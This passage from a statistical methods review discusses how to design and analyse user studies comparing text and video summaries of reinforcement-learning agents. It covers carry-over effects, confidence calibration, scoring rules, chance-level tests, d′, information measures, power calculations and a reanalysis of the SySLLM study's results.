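Counterbalancing the order of the formats removes the effect of practice because practice helps both formats equally. But carry-over between formats may be unequal. People who first read a description of a habit know what to look for when they later watch a video. Watching a video first might help less with a later text, or it might help more, because people have already seen what the text describes.

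Suppose that people who have seen only one format score 70% with text and 60% with video, so the true difference is ten points. The second half of the session could then turn out in different ways:

| Part of the session | Text | Video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Second half, if each format adds 8 points to the other | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| Second half, if text adds 12 points to video and video adds 2 to text | 72% | 72% | 0 points |

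Averaging the two halves gives the correct difference of ten points when carry-over is equal, but gives five when it is unequal, even though the researcher has counterbalanced the order perfectly.

Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the average always equals the true difference plus half the carry-over gap. Here the gap is the boost text gets from an earlier video minus the boost video gets from an earlier text, or 2 − 12 = −10, so the estimate is 10 − 5 = 5. The estimate is right if carry-over is equal on average in the two directions, even if it isn't zero.

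Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. A researcher who doubts the second half can discard it, since the first half is a valid between-participants experiment, but the study then loses the advantage of needing fewer participants. Someone who recruited 48 people instead of 192, expecting a correlation of 0.5, would be left with 24 people per format and a margin of error twice as wide as planned.

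Liu and Zhang advise against testing for unequal carry-over and combining the two halves if the test finds nothing, because the test is weak. They reanalysed an experiment in which 453 people said whether they supported government spending, described either as "welfare" or as "assistance to the poor". With that many people, there was an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points on a three-point scale, but a carry-over gap had to be at least 0.34 points to have the same chance of being detected.

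Choosing the analysis this way also makes the results look more certain than they are. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. In simulations based on the same experiment, the intervals contained it 92.4% of the time when there was no carry-over gap and as little as 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19 points. Liu and Zhang recommend arguing from the design that carry-over should be roughly equal, then reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result.

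*Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) compared designs for survey experiments across six studies and found that measuring people repeatedly introduced little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments with 13,163 people and found that repeated measurement made effects slightly but consistently smaller. They still recommend it in most cases because it makes estimates much more precise.

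However, those experiments mostly asked for political opinions, and people don't learn the right answer to one question about welfare by answering another. People are supposed to learn about an agent from a policy summary, so carry-over in a matching study could be much larger. The best protection is to show each participant different agents in the two formats. Participants may still learn about the environment or the task in the first half, but they won't have learned the habits of the agents in the second.

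### How the SySLLM study assigned its participants

*From Actions to Words* combined the two designs. In the preference task, the researchers counterbalanced the order of the formats, which suits a task that requires comparing them. In the matching task, each person used only the format they had seen first.

The matching results therefore compare two whole sequences. The text group saw a text summary, then a video summary, then matched with texts, while the video group saw a video summary, then a text summary, then matched with videos. The video group had read a summary just before matching, which may have given them ideas about what to look for in the clips, whereas the text group had watched a video since reading theirs.

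This order may have had little effect, since both groups had seen the same amount of each format. A bigger concern is that everyone had already studied one of the three target agents in the preference task, which could hide a real difference between the formats.

Suppose people score 70% with text and 60% with video on an unfamiliar agent, but 80% with either on an agent they have already studied. Half of each group had studied the goal-directed agent, so on that trial the text group would average 75% and the video group 70%, and the difference would shrink from ten points to five. The same would happen with the short-sighted agent, which the other half had studied, but not with the random agent, which was new to everyone.

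The researchers could check for this with the data they already have. For the goal-directed agent, they could compare the formats using only people who had studied the short-sighted agent, and do the reverse for the short-sighted agent. Each comparison would have about 48 people per format, enough to detect a large difference but not a modest one. It would also still not separate the effect of format from the effect of the order of the formats.

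The study doesn't report varying the order of the three matching trials either. If everyone began with the goal-directed agent and finished with the short-sighted one, practice and tiredness would have affected answers about the two agents differently. This wouldn't favour either format by itself, because both groups would have had the same order. But it would be harder to tell whether the text group's greater confidence in the last trial had to do with the short-sighted agent or with its place in the order.

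The researchers' choice was still reasonable for a short study. They wanted both preferences and matching results from a single session, and according to the preprint, they limited the matching task to three questions to keep the experiment concise. If each person had seen more than one format in that task, the researchers would have needed either six trials or a direct comparison of scores from different agents. Linking the format to the earlier order also meant they needed only four versions of the survey.

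The researchers could have fixed the problem with order, with little extra effort, by assigning the matching format separately. Randomly choosing the order and the agent in the preference task, and the format in the matching task, would have given 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With 192 people, each version would have had 24 participants, and the main comparison would still have been between two groups of 96. Half of each group would have seen the text first, and half the video first.

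Separate assignment wouldn't have stopped people from studying one of the agents in advance. To prevent that, the researchers could have used a fourth agent in the preference task or put the matching task first. But if the matching task had come first, people would have rated the formats after using one more than the other, so a fourth agent would have been better.

### A study in which everyone used both formats

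*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* used a within-participants design for its test of factual questions. Each of the 20 participants completed one block with the new summaries and one with the existing format. In each block, they saw two summaries and answered three questions about each. The researchers randomized which format each participant saw first and the order of the questions, and they gave a short tutorial before each block.

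The researchers tested both formats, so the one people saw first didn't determine which was tested, as it had in the SySLLM study. The risk was unequal carry-over from the first block to the second. Participants also learned their scores at the end of each block, before rating the summaries, so they knew how well they had done in the first block when they began the second. Someone who had struggled with the existing format might have tried harder with the new one.

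Liu and Zhang's method gives an idea of how serious this would have to be. It uses the *t*-value, which is the measured difference divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). For a significant result, the smallest carry-over gap that would make it non-significant is:

2 × (1 − 1.96/t) × measured difference

Participants answered 1.15 more questions correctly out of six with the new summaries (*t* = 4.2). On those figures, the finding that the new summaries helped would be in doubt only if seeing the existing format first improved people's later scores by about 1.2 questions more than seeing the new summaries first did. In the eight papers on survey experiments that Liu and Zhang reviewed, this gap averaged about a third of the measured effect, which would be 0.4 questions here. The finding therefore looks fairly safe, although the size of the advantage is less certain.

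With only three agents, it is hard to test everyone on both formats without repeating an agent, so the SySLLM researchers had good reason to use one format per person. With six agents, a researcher can test everyone on both formats and show each agent in only one format.

### A recommended allocation for two formats and six agents

The researcher first divides the six agents into two sets, A–C and D–F, which a pilot suggests are about equally difficult. Each participant then completes three trials with one set and one format, followed by three with the other set and the other format:

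| Group | First three trials | Last three trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text summaries of A, B and C | Video summaries of D, E and F | 48 |
| 2 | Video summaries of A, B and C | Text summaries of D, E and F | 48 |
| 3 | Text summaries of D, E and F | Video summaries of A, B and C | 48 |
| 4 | Video summaries of D, E and F | Text summaries of A, B and C | 48 |
| 5 | No summaries; half the group starts with A, B and C | No summaries; the other set | 48 |

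Within each of the first four groups, eight people get each of the six possible orders of three agents. The software shuffles the videos on every trial. The distractors should come from the same set as the target or from extra agents. They should never come from the other set, because participants would start learning about that set's agents too soon. Extra agents also make it harder to find the answer by elimination.

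In groups 1 to 4, every agent appears equally often in each format and in each half of the session, so an unusually easy agent can't favour text or video. Half of the participants see text first, and the other half see video first. These groups have 192 participants, as many as the SySLLM study kept. This would again give about 96 answers per agent in each format, but for six agents instead of three.

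The fifth group is the no-summary condition. It has to consist of different people, because nobody can forget a summary they have just seen.

The main drawback is the added time. Three more trials add nine 20-second clips, or three minutes of footage, and three more summaries. If researchers also ask participants which format they prefer, those questions should come last. By then, everyone in the first four groups has used each format three times.

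Exclusions will probably leave the groups slightly unequal in size, so the researcher should calculate the difference between text and video separately in each group and give the four groups equal weight. Otherwise, if more of the remaining participants started with text than with video, practice will favour video.

The researcher should also report the first three trials separately. They form a complete between-participants study, with 96 people using each format and none yet exposed to the other. If the difference between text and video is much smaller or larger in the last three trials, unequal carry-over may be the reason, and the result from the first three is safer to rely on.

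## Collecting and reading confidence ratings

A correct choice can come from understanding the summary or from a lucky guess. Suppose 60% of participants pick the right video out of three, and that each of them either knew the answer or guessed blindly. Then 40% knew the answer and 20% (a third of the rest) guessed it correctly, so a third of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Accuracy alone doesn't show which ones. If participants rate their confidence after each choice, the guessers should be less sure than the people who recognised the agent. The ratings can also show when a summary makes people confident in wrong answers.

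Participants should rate their confidence immediately after each choice. Borowski and colleagues collected the choice and the rating with a single click by giving each of the two images its own buttons for three levels of confidence. When participants answered correctly, they were very confident more often with natural reference images than with synthetic ones. Checking for overconfidence also requires the ratings for wrong answers, which the paper reports in an appendix.

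### A rating scale or a probability

A scale from 1 to 7, like the one in the SySLLM study, can show that one group was surer than another, but not whether either group was too sure. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a review of ways to measure how well people judge their own performance, points out that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment. If participants instead give a probability, such as 70%, a researcher can check whether about 70% of the answers with that rating were right.

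With three videos, the scale should run from 33% to 100%, because someone who thinks a video has less than a one in three chance of being correct should choose another one. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* used a scale from 50% to 100% for a choice between two symbols, for the same reason. Labelling the bottom of the scale "pure guess" helps. People who are guessing can still only err upwards, so their average rating will probably be a little above 33%, and a small excess at that end is weak evidence of overconfidence.

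Confidence ratings from 0 to 100 can be compared with accuracy only if participants use them as probabilities. In one condition of *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, participants could treat the numbers as percentages or just give higher numbers when they felt surer. Converting labels into numbers afterwards causes a similar problem. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) converted five levels of confidence into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and reported averages above 0.6 for wrong judgements. People were clearly too sure of those judgements, but the exact averages depend on the spacing the researchers chose.

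### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. If people say 80% on average but are right 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Resolution is how much more confident people are in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Someone can be well calibrated and still have poor resolution, or the reverse.

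The Brier score combines the two. For each answer, the researcher takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose a participant states 90%, 60% and 40% on three trials and gets the first two right:

(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.11

Another participant gives the same answers but states 90% every time:

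(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.9²) / 3 = 0.28

Someone who guesses at random and always states 33% confidence has an expected score of 0.22. The second participant scores worse than that, despite getting two of the three trials right.

Fleming and Lau explain how to split the Brier score into separate parts for calibration and resolution. They describe a person who is right 60% of the time and states 90% for every correct answer and 80% for every error. The table compares this person with two others who are equally accurate:

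| Confidence stated | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Always 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that were right. The Brier score equals 0.24 plus the calibration error minus the resolution. The 0.24 depends only on accuracy here. The person in the middle row perfectly distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, yet has a slightly worse Brier score than someone who says 60% every time. A study should report calibration and resolution separately, because a summary could improve one while worsening the other.

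When confidence is rated from 1 to 7, resolution can also be measured by the area under the curve (AUC). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties usually count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them completely.

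The AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter if one person rates everything higher than another. But *The future of metacognition research* notes that the AUC shifts with accuracy. Suppose again that people either know the answer or guess, and always know which they are doing. At 60% accuracy, a third of the correct answers are lucky guesses, whose ratings look just like those of wrong answers, so the AUC can't exceed 0.83. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 0.94. A summary that helps more people find the right video can therefore raise the AUC without making anyone a better judge of their own answers.

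### Why three trials can't score one person

Meta-d′ is designed to take accuracy into account. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone can tell the options apart. When d′ is zero, the person is guessing and has no way of knowing which guesses were right. As d′ rises, an ideal judge of their own answers could separate right from wrong more reliably. Meta-d′ is the d′ this ideal judge would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the participant's. If a participant has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this to mean that the participant lost 30% of the evidence behind their choices when rating confidence.

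Measuring how well each person's confidence tracks their accuracy takes far more data than a short matching task provides. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures, including meta-d′, by calculating each person's score from different sets of trials. The scores from two sets had an average correlation of 0.86 with 100 trials, but only 0.42 with 50. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person to study individual differences. Most of the measures also apply only to tasks with two options, whereas a matching task usually has three or more.

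With three trials per person, even the AUC is unreliable for individuals. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a 28% chance of getting all three trials right or all three wrong, which leaves no right and wrong answers to compare. Anyone with a mix of the two has only two pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

The researcher can instead combine people within each trial and compare the confidence of those who answered correctly with the confidence of those who didn't. Combining different trials would be misleading. If the random agent is easy to recognise, answers about it will be both more confident and more often correct, which raises the AUC even if nobody can spot their own mistakes. The researcher can also measure calibration for the group. With 96 people per format, the margin of error for accuracy in one trial is about ten percentage points, so an average overconfidence of 20 points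 would be visible.

Larger studies have the same limit. Steyvers and colleagues asked each participant 40 questions, enough to calculate an AUC for each person, but they calculated calibration error only for whole groups because the individual data were too sparse.

### Confidence in the Ms. Pac-Man study

Towers and colleagues had participants rate their confidence after every choice between the four goals, using a five-level scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The table shows the results for the video of a similar situation, which was the best explanation, and for the sentence naming the agent's next action. The counts of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages.

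| Confidence | Right with the video | Right with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Unconfident | 10 of 32 (31%) | 12 of 42 (29%) |
| Neutral | 45 of 92 (49%) | 37 of 129 (29%) |
| Confident | 119 of 213 (56%) | 51 of 172 (30%) |
| Very confident | 35 of 58 (60%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |

With the video, people chose one of the top two confidence levels for 271 of 400 answers, and 57% of those answers were right. With the sentence, they chose the top two levels for 220 of 400 answers, and 28% of those were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The levels aren't probabilities, so nobody can calculate an exact calibration error from them. But people were overconfident with the sentence by any sensible meaning of "confident". The case for overconfidence is weaker for the video, since some people might reasonably call themselves confident at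 57% when there are four options.

Average confidence was also a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. People identified more goals with the reward forecast than with the sentence, but their overall confidence, rated from 1 to 5, averaged 2.94 with the forecast and 3.25 with the sentence.

Towers and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write that accuracy rose with each step in confidence for the video and fell with each step for the sentence. For the video, accuracy was highest among "very unconfident" answers, but there were only five, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. For the sentence, accuracy was almost the same at the three middle levels, and the apparent fall comes from nine answers at one end and 48 at the other.

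With ties counted as half, the AUC is about 0.56 for the video and 0.47 for the sentence. The margin of error is at least 0.05 for each, so the sentence result is compatible with no relationship and the video result is only just above 0.5.

The low figure for the sentence partly reflects how close accuracy was to chance. Nearly all the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so even people who knew exactly when they were guessing could have reached only about 0.59. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.85 for the video. The video gave people much more useful information, but their confidence hardly reflected which answers were right.

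### Why readers were surer about the short-sighted agent

In the SySLLM study, text raised confidence in Q3, the trial about the short-sighted agent, but did not detectably raise accuracy. If the groups were equal in size, the reported test result implies a moderate increase in confidence, about half a standard deviation. This increase would remain significant after a correction for testing confidence in three trials.

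*From Actions to Words* suggests that the text gave readers better cues. If so, they had good reason to be more confident. Someone who has read about the right-wall habit can recognize it in a clip, while someone who has watched a video summary might correctly choose the same clip because of a vague resemblance. The video group may also have been underconfident, and a scale from 1 to 7 can't rule out that the text brought readers' confidence closer to their true accuracy.

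The text could also have made people overconfident. A reader might see the goal-directed agent turn right at a wall once, mistake this for the habit, and choose the wrong clip with high confidence.

Alternatively, the writing may have persuaded people regardless of what it said about the agent. Steyvers and colleagues found evidence of this when people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and its confidence level. However, the text group in the SySLLM study read equally fluent summaries in the other two trials and was about as confident as the video group in those trials. Something more specific to the short-sighted agent's summary, such as a named habit, therefore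 explains the result better than fluency alone.

More recent work shows that explanations can raise confidence alone, but don't always do so. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. They could change their answer and confidence at each stage:

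| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy. However, everyone saw an explanation in the third stage, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle again.

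In a separate study by Cohen and colleagues that used logic questions, people were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had no effect on confidence. Average ratings out of 7 were 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation and 5.78 with none.

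An explanation can also lower confidence for good reasons. In the study where 13 students looked for faults in driving agents, Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight students who used the search system adjusted their confidence in a justifiable way. Some became less sure because they found clips that contradicted their theory. Students who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos also lost confidence, but they did so because the videos didn't help them test their ideas. An average rating wouldn't show that difference, so it helps to ask people why their confidence changed.

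For Q3, the most useful data would be confidence in each format, split by whether the answer was right:

| Explanation for the rise | Readers who were right | Readers who were wrong | Generic text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grounds for certainty | More confident than viewers | No more confident than viewers | Little or no rise |
| Misplaced certainty about the agent | May be more confident than viewers | More confident than viewers | Little or no rise |
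| Persuasive writing | More confident than viewers | More confident than viewers | A similar rise |

The researchers already have the choices and ratings needed for the middle two columns. If 70% of people were right, each group would contain only about 29 wrong answers, so the comparison would detect only a large difference. The last column needs a new control group. Stated probabilities would also let the researchers check for underconfidence, by showing whether the readers' confidence moved towards or away from their accuracy.

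A matching study could also use the staged design, with participants choosing a video and stating their confidence before seeing the summary, and again after reading or watching it. This would show how the summary changes each person's confidence, although some people may stick with their first choice to seem consistent. A group that answers twice without a summary would show how much confidence rises from a second look at the videos.

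### Paying for honest confidence

The bonus in the SySLLM study depended only on correct choices, so someone who clicked 7 every time could earn as much as someone who rated each answer carefully. Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the most on average by reporting their actual confidence.

*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* used a quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into points:

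Points = 100 × [1 − (correct − confidence)²]

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Participants earned £1 for every 15,000 points. Someone who believes they have a 60% chance of being right can expect 76 points if they report 60%, but only 60 if they claim certainty. A linear rule, which subtracts the gap without squaring it, encourages exaggeration because the same person could expect 52 points for reporting 60% and 60 for claiming certainty.

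With three videos, the quadratic rule can reward participants for deliberately choosing the wrong one. Suppose a participant knows that one video is wrong but can't choose between the other two. Picking one of those two and honestly stating 50% earns 75 points on average, while picking the wrong video and stating 33% earns 89. Adding 100 points for every correct choice fixes this, because the best strategy is then to choose the most likely video and state an honest probability.

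Another proper method, matching probability, avoids this problem. If a participant states 70%, the computer draws a random number. If the number is below 70, the bonus depends on whether the participant's choice was right. If it is higher, say 90, the participant instead enters a lottery with a 90% chance of winning. Someone who believes their chance is 70% but states 95% would miss that lottery and be left with the 70% chance. *Metacognition about the past and future* shows that, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the expected reward is 2ps − p², where *p* is the stated probability and *s* the true one. This is highest when *p* equals *s*. The expected reward is then s², so choosing a less likely video never increases it.

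In practice, these rules may not produce more honest answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a version of the quadratic rule that pays in chances of winning a prize. When participants had full information about the payments, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of people told the truth consistently. Participants told the truth most often when the researchers withheld these details. In the published version (2022), they add that false reports leaned towards the middle of the scale. In a matching study, this could make people who recognised the agent look underconfident.

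*Reducing cheap talk?* tested paying people for accurate predictions of their own memory, using a linear rule for simplicity, and found only inconclusive evidence that this improved their judgements. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which complex payment schemes didn't always give better data than a simple unpaid question.

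A short online study can therefore reasonably pay for correct choices and ask for a probability without paying for its accuracy, as long as it includes clear instructions and a practice question. If the accuracy of the confidence ratings is a main outcome, matching probability is worth the extra effort. The researcher can truthfully tell participants that an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus, and explain the formula only to those who ask. The payment and instructions must be the same for text and video, or the researcher won't know whether a difference in confidence came from the summaries.

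## Analysing the choices: chance, differences and sample size

### Testing against chance

If 96 people guess between three videos, 32 will be right on average, but the number will vary from one group of guessers to the next. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each result:

P(k correct) = C(n, k) × (1/m)ᵏ × (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number of options, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The probability of getting at least 41 of 96 answers right by chance is 3.5%, and the probability of getting at least 40 right is 5.4%. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only whether people do better than chance, therefore requires at least 41 correct answers (43%).

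Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, explain why hearing tests shouldn't treat 1/m as the score every guesser gets. However, they judge a score by the probability of getting exactly that score, which is too lenient in large samples. With 96 guessers, the probability of exactly 37 correct answers is 4.7%, but the test should use the probability of 37 or more, which is 16.5%.

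A score far below chance is also informative. A patient who scores that low on a test may be giving wrong answers on purpose. In a matching study, 23 or fewer correct answers out of 96 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, and the likely causes of such a low score are a misleading summary or a mistake in the answer key.

A score of 43% is a low threshold. If everyone either recognised the agent or guessed, it would mean that only 14% recognised it. If true accuracy is 50%, a study of this size has a 94% chance of passing the test. A better comparison is with the score of a no-summary group, which requires a two-group test because the control score is also an estimate.

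Repeating the test makes a false success more likely. Two formats and three trials give six tests against chance. If everyone guessed, about 19% of studies would still have at least one group of 96 with at least 41 correct answers.

### Comparing tasks with different numbers of options

People matched traces to personas with 68.0% accuracy in Hong's pilot, and identified goals from the Ms. Pac-Man videos with 53.0% accuracy. The first task had two options and the second had four, so the raw scores aren't comparable. The usual correction for guessing estimates the share of answers that people knew:

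Share known = (accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

This gives 36% for the personas and 37% for the goals. It assumes that people either know the answer or have no idea, which suits a summary with one decisive detail, such as a habit that only the target has.

More often, one video seems to fit the summary somewhat better than the others. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats this sense of fit as a number that varies from one viewing to the next. For distractors, it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For the target, it varies around d′, and the participant picks the video with the highest value. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* gives the general formula for accuracy:

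Accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ φ(x − d′) dx

The term φ(x − d′) is the probability density of the target having the value *x*, and Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ is the probability that every distractor falls below it. These are the results for a participant with a d′ of 1:

| Options | Accuracy | Share known, by the guessing correction | People needed to show they beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.0% | 52% | 21 |
| 3 | 63.4% | 45% | 16 |
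| 4 | 55.2% | 40% | 14 |

The last column gives the approximate number of people needed for an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test if each does one trial. Adding options reduces this number, but each person has more clips to watch, and the total across everyone rises from 42 clips with two options to 48 with three and 56 with four.

The participant's ability is the same in every row, yet the score corrected for guessing falls from 52% to 40%. So if people judge by degrees of fit, the correction doesn't fully remove the effect of the number of options. On the d′ scale, the persona result is about 0.66 and the Ms. Pac-Man result about 0.93, so the Ms. Pac-Man task no longer looks harder for its participants.

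The same problem affects any study that sets a pass mark. *ASTEROID*, which describes a tablet test of 3D vision, had to adjust its results because reaching 75% correct takes a stronger signal with four options than with two (a d′ of about 1.68 instead of 0.95).

Researchers can use a published table or a free R function instead of solving the integral by hand. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) replaces an earlier table that contained errors, and R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes the function.

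The formula assumes that all the distractors are equally easy to tell from the target, which is rarely true of agents. It also assumes that people don't favour particular options. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of sound recognition with four categories, used a version of the model that allows for such preferences. Even without that adjustment, d′ is useful for rough comparisons between studies, but it shouldn't replace the accuracy figures.

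### How much information the choices convey

Information, measured in bits, is another common scale. If three agents are equally likely to be the target, there are log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about which one the summary describes. The information in a participant's choice is how much knowing that choice reduces this uncertainty.

Fano's inequality gives the least information that is compatible with a given error rate *e*:

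Information ≥ log₂ m − h(e) − e × log₂(m − 1)

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. With three options and an accuracy of 2/3, the bound is 1.585 − 0.918 − 0.333 = 0.33 bits. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) uses a simpler version that is convenient for proofs, but that version gives only 0.06 bits here and is a poor choice for so few options.

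The real amount can be much higher than the bound, depending on which mistakes people make. A confusion matrix records this by counting how often people chose each option for each target. The three readers below have the same accuracy:

| Reader | Mistakes | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes evenly | Picks each wrong video equally often | 2/3 | 0.33 bits |
| Has a default answer | Recognises the goal-directed and random agents half the time, and otherwise picks the short-sighted one | 2/3 | 0.58 bits |
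| Recognises only the random agent | Guesses between the two trained agents | 2/3 | 0.92 bits |

When this reader picks the random agent, no uncertainty remains. When the reader picks a trained agent, which happens two thirds of the time, either trained agent could be the target, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, and subtracting it from the initial 1.585 bits gives the last figure, 0.918 bits.

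The second reader follows an example in *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018), which shows that an error rate doesn't determine the amount of information. The paper also discusses an upper limit on that amount, which is 0.92 bits for three equally likely agents and an accuracy of 2/3. The limit assumes that people always choose the option they have most reason to believe is right, so someone who uses a summary poorly may have taken in more than 0.92 bits.

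*Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that Fano's bound may vastly underestimate the information, and describes calculating it from the confusion matrix instead. This calculation needs plenty of data, because chance alone makes the matrix uneven, so even pure guessing appears to convey some information. With three targets, this false signal averages about 0.1 bits for 30 answers and about 0.01 bits for 288.

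A reader with a higher figure doesn't necessarily understand the agents better. The reader with 0.92 bits can't tell the two trained agents apart at all, while the one with 0.33 bits usually can. The matrix is therefore the most important thing to publish, and it only makes sense if every target has the same set of agents as options.

### Detecting a difference between text and video

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if there is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two separate groups who each do one trial, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

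n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies, and 7.85 corresponds to 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. If the better format has an accuracy of 75%, the requirements are:

| Accuracy with the other format | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 points | 86 |
| 60% | 15 points | 150 |
| 65% | 10 points | 326 |
| 70% | 5 points | 1,248 |

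Halving the difference between groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. With 96 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, such as 78% against 60%. It would probably miss a ten-point difference, even though a format that much better would be worth choosing.

Many user studies are far smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. With two groups of ten and one trial per person, a study could reliably detect only a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

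Researchers should state the difference they want to detect in percentage points. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations given through conversation, planned for 318 people in six groups by assuming a conventional "medium" effect, f = 0.25. In a comparison of two groups, that effect is half a standard deviation, or about 22 percentage points for a single trial with an accuracy of around 75%. Most people would call that a large difference.

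### Recovering the SySLLM counts

Admoni and colleagues give an odds ratio and a chi-square value for each of their three trials, but not the number of correct answers. A reader can still work out an approximate confidence interval, because the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is roughly:

|ln(odds ratio)| / √(chi-square)

For Q1, the trial about the goal-directed agent, the standard error is 0.537 / 1.026 = 0.52. The back-calculated 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.6. For Q3, the trial about the short-sighted agent, it runs from about 0.65 to 2.9. Both intervals include 1, the value for no difference, but they also include large differences in either direction.

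These intervals are somewhat too wide if the chi-square values include Yates's correction, an adjustment that makes the test more cautious. They almost certainly do. With that correction, the counts below reproduce all six published figures to four decimal places:

| Trial | Right in the group of 93 | Right in the group of 99 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, goal-directed | 78 (83.9%) | 89 (89.9%) | −6.0 points (−15.6 to 3.5) |
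| Q2, random | 49 (52.7%) | 59 (59.6%) | −6.9 points (−20.9 to 7.1) |
| Q3, short-sighted | 70 (75.3%) | 68 (68.7%) | 6.6 points (−6.1 to 19.2) |

These counts give an interval for the odds ratio of 0.25 to 1.4 in Q1 and 0.74 to 2.6 in Q3. The published figures don't identify the groups, but the group of 93 was probably the text group. It comes first in the odds ratios, and the text group comes first in the preprint's tests of confidence, which subtract the video group's average from the text group's.

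The preprint's abstract claims that the written summaries "match or surpass" the videos at identifying agents, but these results don't support "surpass". If the group of 93 did read the text, readers did worse than viewers in two of the three trials, although chance could easily explain all three differences. "Match" is also doubtful for individual agents, because the intervals include results where the text is as much as 16 points worse for the goal-directed agent and 21 points worse for the random one.

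Both groups did worst on the random agent, although it seems the easiest of the three to recognise. After the correction for guessing, only 29% of one group and 39% of the other knew the answer. Perhaps the short-sighted agent looked as aimless while it was searching for a key, or the clips didn't show the random agent dropping keys and trying the door repeatedly. The number of people who chose each wrong video would help to distinguish these explanations.

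### Showing that two formats are equally good

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To show that two formats are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that text is worse than the other format by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than that. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

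If both formats have a true accuracy of 75% and the margin is ten points, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 320

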